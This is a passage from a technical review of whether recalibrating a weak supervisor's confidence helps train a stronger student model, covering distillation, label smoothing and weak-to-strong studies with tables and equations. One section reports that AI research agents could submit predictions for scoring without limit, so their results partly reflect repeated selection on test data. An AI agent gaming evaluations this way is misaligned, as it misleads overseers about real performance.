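| CIFAR-10 | 14%, 4.8% | 23%, 7.3% | 79%, 3.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 48%, 6.0% | 61%, 9.7% | 81%, 2.5% |
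| Tiny-ImageNet | 33%, 11.1% | 37%, 16.3% | 59%, 1.4% |

Temperature scaling raised coverage on every dataset, but it also raised the error, which ended above the limit each time. The raw scores would also keep more labels if more errors were allowed, so the extra coverage is not clear evidence of an improvement. Colander's advantage is much larger and comes with less error on three of the four datasets. But the full CIFAR-10 run used 8,000 validation labels and another 2,000 labeled examples to choose settings, far more than the company's 500.

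Recalibration can help a retention threshold if it corrects some groups of examples more than others, because this changes how the examples rank by confidence. Candès and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's stated uncertainty separately for five groups of news articles, sorted by the political leaning of their source. The share of articles that needed no expert label rose from 13.7% to 16.7%, with the total error still below 5%. This gain is only modest evidence, because it is about the size of the variation between runs.

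All of these experiments except the chess study evaluate a threshold by the labels it retains, not by how well a separate student learns from them. *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the Colander team, evaluates the trained model. Its method learns both the scores and the thresholds for semi-supervised training, in which a model learns partly from its own labels, and the paper reports significant gains in the final model's accuracy. However, there was no separate student, and the method changed the scores and the thresholds together, so the gains can't be credited to the thresholds alone.

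## Does a better-calibrated teacher produce a better student in ordinary distillation?

Distillation research measures the accuracy of a separate student, which most of the threshold experiments did not. In ordinary distillation, a large network (the teacher) trains a smaller one (the student) that is meant to replace it. Softening an overconfident teacher's probabilities usually makes its students slightly more accurate. But researchers have mostly chosen the amount of softening by hand instead of fitting it to gold labels, and some other methods of improving a teacher's probabilities have made its students worse.

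### Calibration error across 17 teachers

*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park et al., 2025) distilled 17 pretrained image classifiers into two small networks on CIFAR-100. It measured each teacher's miscalibration by adaptive calibration error (ACE), which resembles ECE but checks the probabilities of all 100 classes and puts the same number of images in every bin. The next table shows the share (R²) of the variation in student accuracy that each property of the teacher accounts for.

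| Student | Teacher's calibration error | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Teachers with lower calibration error had more accurate students, and teacher accuracy predicted student accuracy less well. In another experiment, a teacher with 77.4% accuracy produced a student with 74.4%, while a teacher with 75.5% produced one with 75.4%.

The correlation doesn't show that the teachers' calibration affected the students. The 17 teachers also differed in architecture and size, which could affect both their calibration and how easily a small network can learn from them. Kim and colleagues therefore also divided individual teachers' logits by 1.5 before distillation, which lowered their confidence without changing their predictions.

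| Dataset | Teacher and student | Pairs | Change in student accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | same family | 6 | +0.13 to +0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | different families | 5 | −0.16 to +2.17 |
| ImageNet | both kinds | 2 | +0.94 and +2.97 |

Ten of the eleven CIFAR-100 students improved. Each figure averages three runs, which typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the smallest changes could be noise. The largest gain, on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), is partly due to a poor baseline, because standard distillation had left that student slightly less accurate than training it without a teacher.

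Kim and colleagues explain the gains by splitting an overconfident teacher's output into a calibrated part and a hard label:

$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y,$$

where $k$ is the degree of overconfidence and $y$ puts all the probability on the true class. If the student's loss gives weight $\lambda$ to the teacher and $1-\lambda$ to the true labels, the total weight on hard labels is $1-\lambda+\lambda k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, hard labels get 55% of the weight instead of the intended 10%. An overconfident teacher therefore adds little to the labels the student already has.

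### Calibrating a teacher and softening it

Calibrating a teacher means choosing the temperature at which its confidence best matches its accuracy on gold labels. Softening a teacher only requires a temperature above 1, which might be chosen, for example, because students do better with it. Kim and colleagues softened their teachers, using a default temperature of 1.5 for all of them, and saw gains at temperatures between 1.5 and 3. They say temperature scaling has the advantage of needing no extra validation set, but this is true only if the temperature isn't fitted. Their main results therefore don't test recalibration on gold labels.

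A temperature of 1.5 was still a reasonable guess for overconfident image classifiers. For one teacher, it reduced ECE from 9.3% to 2.9%. But the teacher's ACE, which had closely tracked student accuracy, rose from 0.081 to 0.131, and its student still gained about one point of accuracy. Students also did well with temperatures that left the teacher underconfident. Kim and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher offsets the true labels, which are in effect 100% confident. If so, the best temperature for the student depends on how much weight the true labels get, and may not be the one that calibrates the teacher.

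The closest thing to a test of recalibration in their paper is a smaller experiment with vector scaling, which does need a validation set. It raised student accuracy with all nine teachers, by 0.08 to 0.82 points and by 0.42 on average, compared with an average of 0.47 for the simpler temperature method. Fitting a more flexible correction to labels therefore did no better overall than softening. Vector scaling can also change the teacher's predictions, so some of its effect may not come from calibration.

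The effect of temperature on the student's confidence also depends on whose logits it divides. Standard distillation applies the same temperature $\tau$ to both networks, so a student that matches its teacher perfectly has $z_{\text{student}}/\tau = z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau$. The temperature cancels, and the student ends up as confident as the teacher. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues kept a shared temperature of 4 but also divided the teacher's logits by 1.5. A perfect match then gives $z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}}/1.5$, so the student inherits the lower confidence.

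Experiments in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) fit this account. When teacher and student shared a temperature, students had almost the same ECE as their teachers. When only the teacher's outputs were softened, students were generally better calibrated than their teachers. At the best settings, they were also significantly more accurate than students trained with a shared temperature. A company that corrects its weak labels should therefore leave the student's logits unscaled, or the correction may not carry over to the student's final probabilities.

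Even a temperature fitted to gold labels has a different effect in ordinary distillation, because the student usually trains on the same images as its teacher. A large teacher classifies nearly all of these correctly, so its high confidence on them is justified. A temperature that makes its confidence accurate on new images makes it too low on the training images. The softened labels may still help by regularizing the student or by giving more weight to the similarities between classes that the teacher has learned. But they can't help by correcting inflated confidence in wrong labels, since the teacher produces hardly any on these images.

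### A temperature fitted to validation labels

Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, had proposed the idea earlier, and they did fit the temperature to labels. They wanted to know why large teachers sometimes produce worse students than medium-sized ones, and they suspected overconfidence. Their teachers were ResNets (a standard family of image classifiers) of 50 to 152 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They chose temperatures by minimizing log loss on a validation set. The resulting temperatures, about 1.4 to 1.5, lowered the teachers' ECE from 3.1–3.4% to 1.4–2.1%.

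| Teacher | 18-layer student | 34-layer student | 50-layer student | 101-layer student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | +0.03 | −0.30 | – | – |
| 101 layers | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.30 | – |
| 152 layers | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.42 | +0.28 |

The table gives the change in student accuracy in percentage points. Eight of nine students improved, but the average gain was only 0.13 points. An accuracy near 95.6% on a test set of 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and Yang and Song report no repeated runs.

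Yang and Song conclude that larger teachers, once calibrated, produce better students. That holds for the 34-layer and 50-layer students, but the 18-layer student's accuracy fell slightly, from 95.64% to 95.51%, as its calibrated teacher got larger. A bigger problem than noise is that the fitted temperature replaced the usual distillation temperature, whose value they do not report. If that value was above 1.5, as it often is in distillation, calibration made the teacher's labels sharper than in the baseline, and the experiment compared two degrees of softening.

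### The dispute over label smoothing

Label smoothing improves calibration during training by lowering the true class's target slightly below 1 and spreading the difference evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that it cut the ECE of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.150 to 0.024, close to the 0.021 they got with a fitted temperature.

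Yet teachers trained with label smoothing produced worse students. On MNIST, an ordinary teacher had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. A smoothed teacher had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, where the students saw no true labels, distilling from smoothed teachers was no better, and sometimes worse, than training the student directly with label smoothing.

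Müller and colleagues attribute this to lost information. An ordinary teacher may give one handwritten 2 a small probability of being a 3 and another a small probability of being a 7, which gives the student information about each image. Label smoothing trains the teacher to give all the wrong classes equal probability, so these differences largely disappear.

The finding shows that good calibration does not make a good teacher, but it is weak evidence against recalibration. Müller and colleagues measured calibration on different datasets from the ones they used to train students. Temperature scaling also loses no information, because multiplying the scaled logits by the temperature restores the original output. Isotonic regression is more likely to lose information because it merges different scores.

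Two years later, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) disputed that smoothing the teacher's labels harms the student. Its student image classifiers, also trained without true labels, did as well or better with smoothed teachers. Shen, Liu and colleagues argued that smoothing mainly erases similarities between classes that are easy to tell apart, while moving similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart. They also concluded that the teacher's accuracy is the main influence on the student, which conflicts with the correlations that Kim and colleagues later reported.

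In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) traced the disagreement to the distillation temperature. They trained ResNet-18 students without true labels and applied the same temperature to teacher and student. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Dataset | Teacher | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
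| ImageNet | ordinary | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet | smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| Bird species | ordinary | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Bird species | smoothed | 80.9% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teachers did no harm and helped slightly on the bird dataset. At higher temperatures their students got worse, because the targets gave more weight to similar wrong classes and the student's internal representations of similar classes, such as two kinds of poodle, became more alike. Softening an ordinary teacher helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, so it isn't a reliable improvement either. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a temperature of 1 worked best at every model size and that temperatures above 3 hurt, particularly for small students.

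### Changing the teacher instead of its scores

Morad and colleagues improved the teacher's probabilities by averaging the predictions of several networks, which they drew from a normal distribution placed around the trained teacher's weights (a Laplace approximation). On 12 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, these teachers were about half a point less accurate than the originals, but 11 of the 12 students were more accurate, by up to 3 points. Students gained more, 0.8 to 4.3 points, from teachers trained from the start as distributions over networks, but those teachers were also more accurate.

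The Laplace result is good evidence that a teacher's accuracy isn't all that matters. It is weaker evidence about recalibration, because averaging over several networks can change which examples and classes get more probability. Morad and colleagues also tested teachers trained with squared error, which others had proposed as a way to bring a teacher's probabilities closer to the true ones. In all six same-family pairs, their students did worse than those of ordinary teachers. In one pair, the student lost 0.9 points of accuracy even though its teacher gained 1.3.

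*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) also trains the teacher to be less certain where it lacks knowledge, instead of rescaling its outputs afterwards. It reports better students, but it also adjusts the transferred labels to keep the teacher's errors from spreading, so the gain can't be credited to the teacher's uncertainty alone.

### A language model's stated confidence, distilled into BERT

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* describes the experiment whose materials are closest to those in the company's task. GPT-5-nano rated texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness, and gave its confidence that each rating was close to the human one. The researchers divided the scale into ten classes (eleven for one dataset). If the model's confidence was 80%, the class containing its rating got a probability of 0.80 and the other classes shared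 the remaining 0.20. The researchers then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on these soft labels.

| Confidence | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, as stated | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| BERT, trained on those confidences | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5-nano, after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.161 |

BERT was better calibrated than its teacher, GPT-5-nano, on all nine measures the study compared. But the soft labels used the teacher's raw stated confidences, with no correction from gold labels, so this result tests distillation and not recalibration. BERT probably became less confident because it couldn't predict which class GPT-5-nano would choose, and a drop in confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident model. BERT's Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Platt scaling on gold labels worked far better, but the study did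 not train BERT on the corrected confidences, which would have been the useful comparison here.

The study also does not establish any effect on accuracy. It describes task performance as preserved, but it reports no accuracy for BERT and no correlation between BERT's ratings and human ones.

A student's calibration can improve for reasons unrelated to its teacher's calibration. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) left the teacher overconfident and trained the student partly on altered images, such as blends of two pictures. On CIFAR-100, every student ended up better calibrated than its teacher, with an ECE up to five times lower than that of a student trained alone. When they instead gave the teacher less weight, the student's calibration improved but its accuracy fell, so better calibration in a student is not evidence of better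 accuracy.

### Why the results may not carry over to a weak supervisor

Many of these students also learned from true labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, true labels had 10% of the weight in the student's loss on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet. Some of the label-smoothing studies didn't give students the true labels directly, but the teachers had trained on the same images and reproduced those labels almost perfectly, so the students still received them indirectly. A strong student that trains only on weak labels doesn't have true labels to correct its supervisor's errors.

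The explanation that overconfidence merely adds hard labels also changes when the teacher is often wrong, because the hard labels are the teacher's answers, not the true ones. In the company's top confidence bin, the supervisor's confidence is 0.97 when it should be 0.86. This gives a $k$ of about 0.79, so hard labels get 79% of the weight, and 14% of them are wrong. Correcting the confidence could therefore matter more for a weak supervisor than for the accurate teachers in these studies, but it would not remove the errors. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a less accurate teacher with fairly stable calibration passed that calibration on to its student, but the student could not become much more accurate than the teacher.

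Machine translation is closer to the company's situation, because a translation model correctly predicts only about 80% of the next words in its training data. Müller and colleagues point out that a student can learn such errors from its teacher, and that it is unclear whether an ordinary or a smoothed teacher would be better. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried both on English-to-German translation at a temperature of 1. The smoothed teacher's student scored 25.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the ordinary teacher's scored 24.9. The difference is small, and the teachers were the same kind of model as the students, not weaker ones.

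The number of classes matters too. With 100 classes, softening gives the student more information about which classes resemble each other. The company's student can't gain in this way because it has only two classes, and so only one wrong answer.

Finally, a student smaller than its teacher often has to average the labels because it can't copy each one. A larger student may reproduce more of its supervisor's individual mistakes, though it may also have learned enough in pretraining to avoid them, unlike a small image classifier trained from scratch.

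## Does recalibration help when the student is stronger than the teacher?

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have trained the same strong student once on raw weak labels and once on recalibrated ones. Kim and colleagues used softened teachers to train smaller students, and Yao and colleagues' bounds do not predict a gain in accuracy. The closest experiments use a weak supervisor's confidence for other purposes, such as selecting labels, weighting them or mixing them with the student's own predictions. They still give some idea of when recalibration could matter.

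### How miscalibrated are weak supervisors?

This depends largely on how the supervisor was trained. Burns and colleagues described their supervisors as typically well calibrated. They had made them by finetuning base models, which are pretrained but not trained to chat, for two epochs on gold labels. Models trained to chat are often much worse calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when they used the chat template, which formats a prompt as a conversation. Accuracy was about five percentage points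 higher for the instruction-tuned models with the chat template than for the base models.

Kong and colleagues found a similar difference in three families of models with about 8 billion parameters and measured how much of it temperature scaling removes. The table gives their results on MMLU-Redux, a version of the same benchmark.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Tuned ECE after temperature scaling |
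|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 83% | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 71% | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 76% | 80% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 |

A single temperature fitted to gold labels removes most of the calibration error, but tuning also seems to have made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling doesn't fix that. After scaling, the tuned Llama model's Brier score is 0.187. A constant confidence of 0.709, its accuracy, would give 0.206, so its confidences improve on a constant by only 0.019, compared with 0.069 for the base model. The other two families show the same pattern on this benchmark. A company choosing between the tuned and base versions as its supervisor would have to weigh the tuned version's advantage of about five points in label accuracy against the base version's more informative confidences.

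In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest why base models start out calibrated. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its log loss. Because pretraining minimizes log loss, it should already have made such a simple improvement. In their experiments with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not.

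The same argument plausibly applies to the supervisors that Burns and colleagues used, which learned their task by minimizing cross-entropy and stopped training before they could memorize much. It doesn't apply to a chat model that the company prompts for labels, a model that writes out its reasoning first, or training aimed at benchmark scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who observed that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

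Some of a chat model's overconfidence comes from how the question is asked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". Attributing the answer to the user lowered ECE by 0.10 with the first method and 0.26 with the second, without any gold labels. The company could do this before fitting a map, as long as it uses the same prompt for the gold examples and the pool.

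### Keeping only the most confident labels

Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. On both language tasks and chess puzzles, this helped when the weak labels were very poor, with an accuracy of about 60%, but stopped helping when accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

A rough calculation shows why the benefit disappears quickly. If errors are random, each wrong label cancels a right one, so a label with accuracy $a$ contributes a net signal of $2a-1$ on average. The noise per label stays about the same, and averaging $n$ labels reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. So $n$ weak labels are worth roughly $n(2a-1)^2$ correct ones. The table applies this to a pool of 10,000 labels.

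| Accuracy of all 10,000 labels | Worth in correct labels | Accuracy needed in the top 20% | Accuracy needed in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 72% | 95% |
| 70% | 1,600 | 95% | impossible |
| 80% | 3,600 | impossible | impossible |

The last two columns give the accuracy the filtered labels need to be as useful as the whole pool. If 60% of the pool's labels are right, the supervisor's most confident fifth needs to be 72% right. If 80% are right, even 2,000 perfect labels are less useful than the 10,000 noisy ones.

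Real weak labels differ from this model in ways that could favor filtering. A pretrained student may need only a few hundred examples to learn a familiar task, so losing examples may matter less. A supervisor's mistakes are also often systematic, so adding more examples doesn't average them out. However, a filter removes systematic mistakes only if the supervisor assigns them low confidence. Examples labeled with high confidence also tend to be easy, so they may teach the student little about harder ones.

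The company can learn little about recalibration from this result. The filter selects by rank within each class, so it would keep nearly all the same examples after temperature or Platt scaling. Platt scaling can flip some labels, but mainly those with confidences near 0.5, which the filter discards.

Filtering was more successful on preference data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used models of 125 and 500 million parameters to label which of two answers people would prefer, then trained larger models on those labels. Training on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences generally worked better than training on all of them. The weak models were right on 63% to 69% of pairs, close to the range in which Burns and colleagues saw a benefit. By the rough rule above, at 63% accuracy the top 30% would need to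 be only about 74% right to match the full pool. The best cutoff varied between datasets, and too strict a cutoff made results much worse.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of confident and randomly chosen labels, so that losing examples would not affect the comparison. On multiple-choice questions, the confident labels raised the average accuracy of eight students by only 0.1 percentage points, with individual results between −0.3 and +0.4. On mathematics problems, the average gain over four students was 0.2 points, but choosing labels by the teacher's stated confidence was slightly worse than choosing at random for all four. So either the confident labels were hardly more accurate than the others or they were less useful to learn from.

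Putting five solved examples in the teacher's prompt before computing the multiple-choice confidences raised the average gain over random selection to 1.5 points. A trust score learned from the teacher's internal activations did even better for seven of the eight students. The five solved examples use very few gold labels and, unlike a recalibration map, can change which labels look reliable.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested a different kind of filter in its replication of weak-to-strong training. It used a model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) to supervise one with 8 billion (Llama 3). It trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the weak labels from the larger model's internal activations, then dropped the examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the weak label, usually 10% of the data. Students trained on the remainder did worse than students trained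 on everything. Losing a tenth of the examples should do little harm, so the probes probably either were poor at finding the wrong labels or removed correct labels that the student needed. The filter did not use the supervisor's confidence, so this result is not evidence about recalibration either.

### A loss that reinforces the student's own predictions

The best method that Burns and colleagues found for language tasks reduces the influence of the weak labels. Their auxiliary confidence loss is ordinary cross-entropy with a different target:

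$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\,\hat y_{\text{student}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's soft label, and $\hat y_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding threshold varies by batch so that half the examples count as positive, which suits the balanced datasets used. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

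With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. If the weak labels here were as well calibrated as Burns and colleagues say they typically were, then plain finetuning on calibrated labels recovered only about a quarter of the gap. That is a reason to expect only modest gains from recalibration when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. Gains could still be larger if the supervisor is badly calibrated, or if recalibration corrects errors that differ between groups of inputs and cancel out in the overall calibration.

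The loss would also undo much of the recalibration. If recalibration lowers a soft label from 0.83 to 0.70 and the student already leans toward "correct", then with $\alpha = 0.75$ the target falls only from 0.96 to 0.93. A student that learned this target would be 93% confident in answers that are correct 70% of the time. If the company needs accurate probabilities from the student, it would do better to recalibrate the student on gold labels after training.

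The weak labels have most of their influence early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.97 and the student leans toward "incorrect". The target stays above 0.5 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.48, about 13% of the way through training. If a temperature of 1.87 lowers the supervisor's probability to 0.865, the target crosses 0.5 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.42, about 11% of the way through. After the 13% mark, the target favors the student's answer with either label. Recalibration can still affect which way the student leans by then, but only during that short part of training.

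Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss, in which the target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logits. If the supervisor assigns "correct" a probability of 0.97 and the student assigns it 0.10, the target is 0.78. If recalibration lowers the supervisor's probability to 0.865, the target falls below 0.5, to 0.42. The scale of the supervisor's logits determines their weight relative to the student's, so recalibration would matter far more with this loss than with the confidence loss. In early tests, the product loss beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss.

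In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested both losses again with soft weak labels and a 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B. The datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss |
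|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and the product loss in five. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, both left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Plain finetuning had gained only one point there, so the student's own predictions were probably not good enough to reinforce. None of these runs recalibrated the weak labels, although the product loss would be a natural choice for testing recalibration.

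EleutherAI's results for the confidence loss were weaker. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no difference, a split at least that favorable would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the loss's deficits on the other five datasets must have been relatively large. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at comparable model sizes, so the two studies don't conflict. EleutherAI also tried a loss that penalized uncertain predictions and one that trained the student only on examples where its predictions were uncertain, but neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The group suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the larger model's knowledge of these tasks, which would leave little for better weak labels to add.

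EleutherAI calculated PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy, so a student that only became better calibrated would show no gain. Anyone testing recalibration with this metric would need to measure the student's calibration separately.

Gold labels could also help the company decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that students often became less accurate late in training as they learned to copy the supervisor's errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, choosing the best stopping point with true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points. They considered this cheating because they used the test set to choose the stopping point. A company with 500 gold labels could legitimately use some of them this way, but it would gain less because a few hundred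 examples give a noisy estimate of accuracy. A fair test of recalibration should therefore also compare it with using the same labels for early stopping.

### Weak confidence in Anthropic's automated research

At Anthropic, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model. Several of the methods use the weak model's confidence. In one baseline, which the researchers tuned by hand, the student trained only on labels the weak model was confident about. Like the other hand-tuned methods, it recovered at most 23% of the gap, as mentioned earlier.

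One of the agents' methods starts from the same idea but keeps all the examples. It trains the student for two epochs on the more confident half of the weak labels, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Its advantage over the baseline fits the earlier arithmetic, in which filtering hurts mainly by removing examples. However, the size of that advantage is unreliable, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their scores partly reflect repeated selection on the test data.

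Temperature scaling would keep the same examples in the confident half but change the soft labels in both phases, so the curriculum would be a reasonable setting for testing recalibration.

A method with a fixed confidence target would be more sensitive to recalibration. One such method, with a PGR of 0.75, scores examples partly by how close the weak model's confidence is to 0.89, on the view that higher confidence may reflect a shortcut and lower confidence may be noise. Recalibration would change which examples it prefers. With a temperature of 1.87, a raw confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.865, which is close to the target, while a raw 0.89 drops to 0.75.

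The agents' posterior-label method, with a PGR of 0.78, comes closest to correcting the weak model's probabilities. It works in four steps:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the answers. The results serve as a prior probability for each pair.
2. It estimates how reliable the weak label is for each pair. The estimate depends on the weak model's confidence, the strong model's margin, how stable that margin is across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
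3. It combines the weak label with the prior by Bayes' rule, and then tempers the result, making confident labels sharper and uncertain ones softer.
4. It trains the student on these labels, uses the student's predictions to estimate the weak model's reliability again, and repeats the process once.

Suppose the weak model prefers answer A. For pairs like this one, it does so 80% of the time when A really is better and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the strong model's prior for A is 0.40, the new label is

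$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.64.$$

If the weak model preferred A equally often in both cases, its label would carry no information and the result would stay at 0.40.

Like a recalibration map, the second step estimates how much to trust a label given its confidence, but it uses the strong model's predictions where recalibration would use gold labels. The resulting labels also contain information from the strong model that the weak model lacked, which could account for most of the gain. The tempering step changes the sharpness of the labels much as temperature scaling does, but it also sets the amount without gold labels.

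Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to a weak prior, since the base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal. A map fitted on gold labels would not have depended on the base model's preferences, but it also could not have used the strong model's knowledge.

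### Soft labels, hard labels and rescaled weights

The supervisor's probabilities matter only if students learn more from soft labels than from hard ones. Direct comparisons in weak-to-strong training are hard to find. Burns and colleagues used both kinds of label, but on tasks too different for a comparison. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends soft labels to several supervisors and to generated text. For generated text, its method preserves the probability the weak model gave to each word, even when the strong model splits the word into different tokens. The method has no step that corrects overconfidence, so any overconfidence in the weak model's probabilities carries over to the new targets.

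In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *DA-Cal* (2026) reports that replacing hard machine-made labels with uncalibrated soft ones lowered mIoU, a measure of overlap with the true regions, by 7.0%, even though it improved ECE by 0.04. The paper attributes the drop to miscalibration, because perfectly calibrated soft labels should give the same training signal on average as hard ones. Like the variance result of Menon and colleagues, that equivalence holds only for hard labels drawn at random, not for the usual hard label, which is always the most likely class. Soft and hard labels could therefore still give different results even with perfect calibration. The experiment is still evidence that uncalibrated soft labels can be worse than hard ones, but its student was not stronger than its teacher.

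The closest thing to a test of recalibration with a stronger student is an experiment by Afzali and colleagues on weighting weak preference labels. They kept every pair but multiplied its training loss by a weight based on the weak model's confidence. Their main weight is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the weak model's probability that its preferred answer is better. The weight is 0 when the weak model is undecided and approaches 1 as the model becomes certain.

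This weighting is closely related to training on soft labels. Let $m$ be the student's logit for the weak model's preferred answer, which is 0 at the start of preference training. The gradients of the two losses with respect to $m$ are

$$\text{soft label: } \sigma(m) - p, \qquad \text{weighted hard label: } -(2p-1)\,(1-\sigma(m)).$$

At $m=0$, both equal $\tfrac12 - p$, so the student's first step is the same with either label, and an error in $p$ distorts it in the same way. Later, training on the soft label stops raising the student's probability once it reaches $p$, while training on the weighted hard label keeps raising it toward 1.

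Afzali and colleagues compared four ways of turning the score difference $d$ into a weight, using a 0.5-billion-parameter weak model and a 7-billion-parameter student. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the student's answer after preference training higher than its answer before. The table shows this rate, averaged over three datasets, and the weight each formula gives to an uncertain pair and a confident pair.

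| Weight | At $p=0.60$ | At $p=0.95$ | Ratio | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2p-1$ | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 72.7% |
| $p$ | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 69.4% |
| $d$, capped at 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 68.4% |
| $0.2d$, capped at 1 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 7.3 | 70.1% |

All four weighting formulas rank the pairs in the same order, except for ties at the cap. The students' results still differ by up to 4.3 points, which suggests that the values of the confidences can matter even when their order is the same. The two formulas that give uncertain pairs much less weight than confident ones did best.

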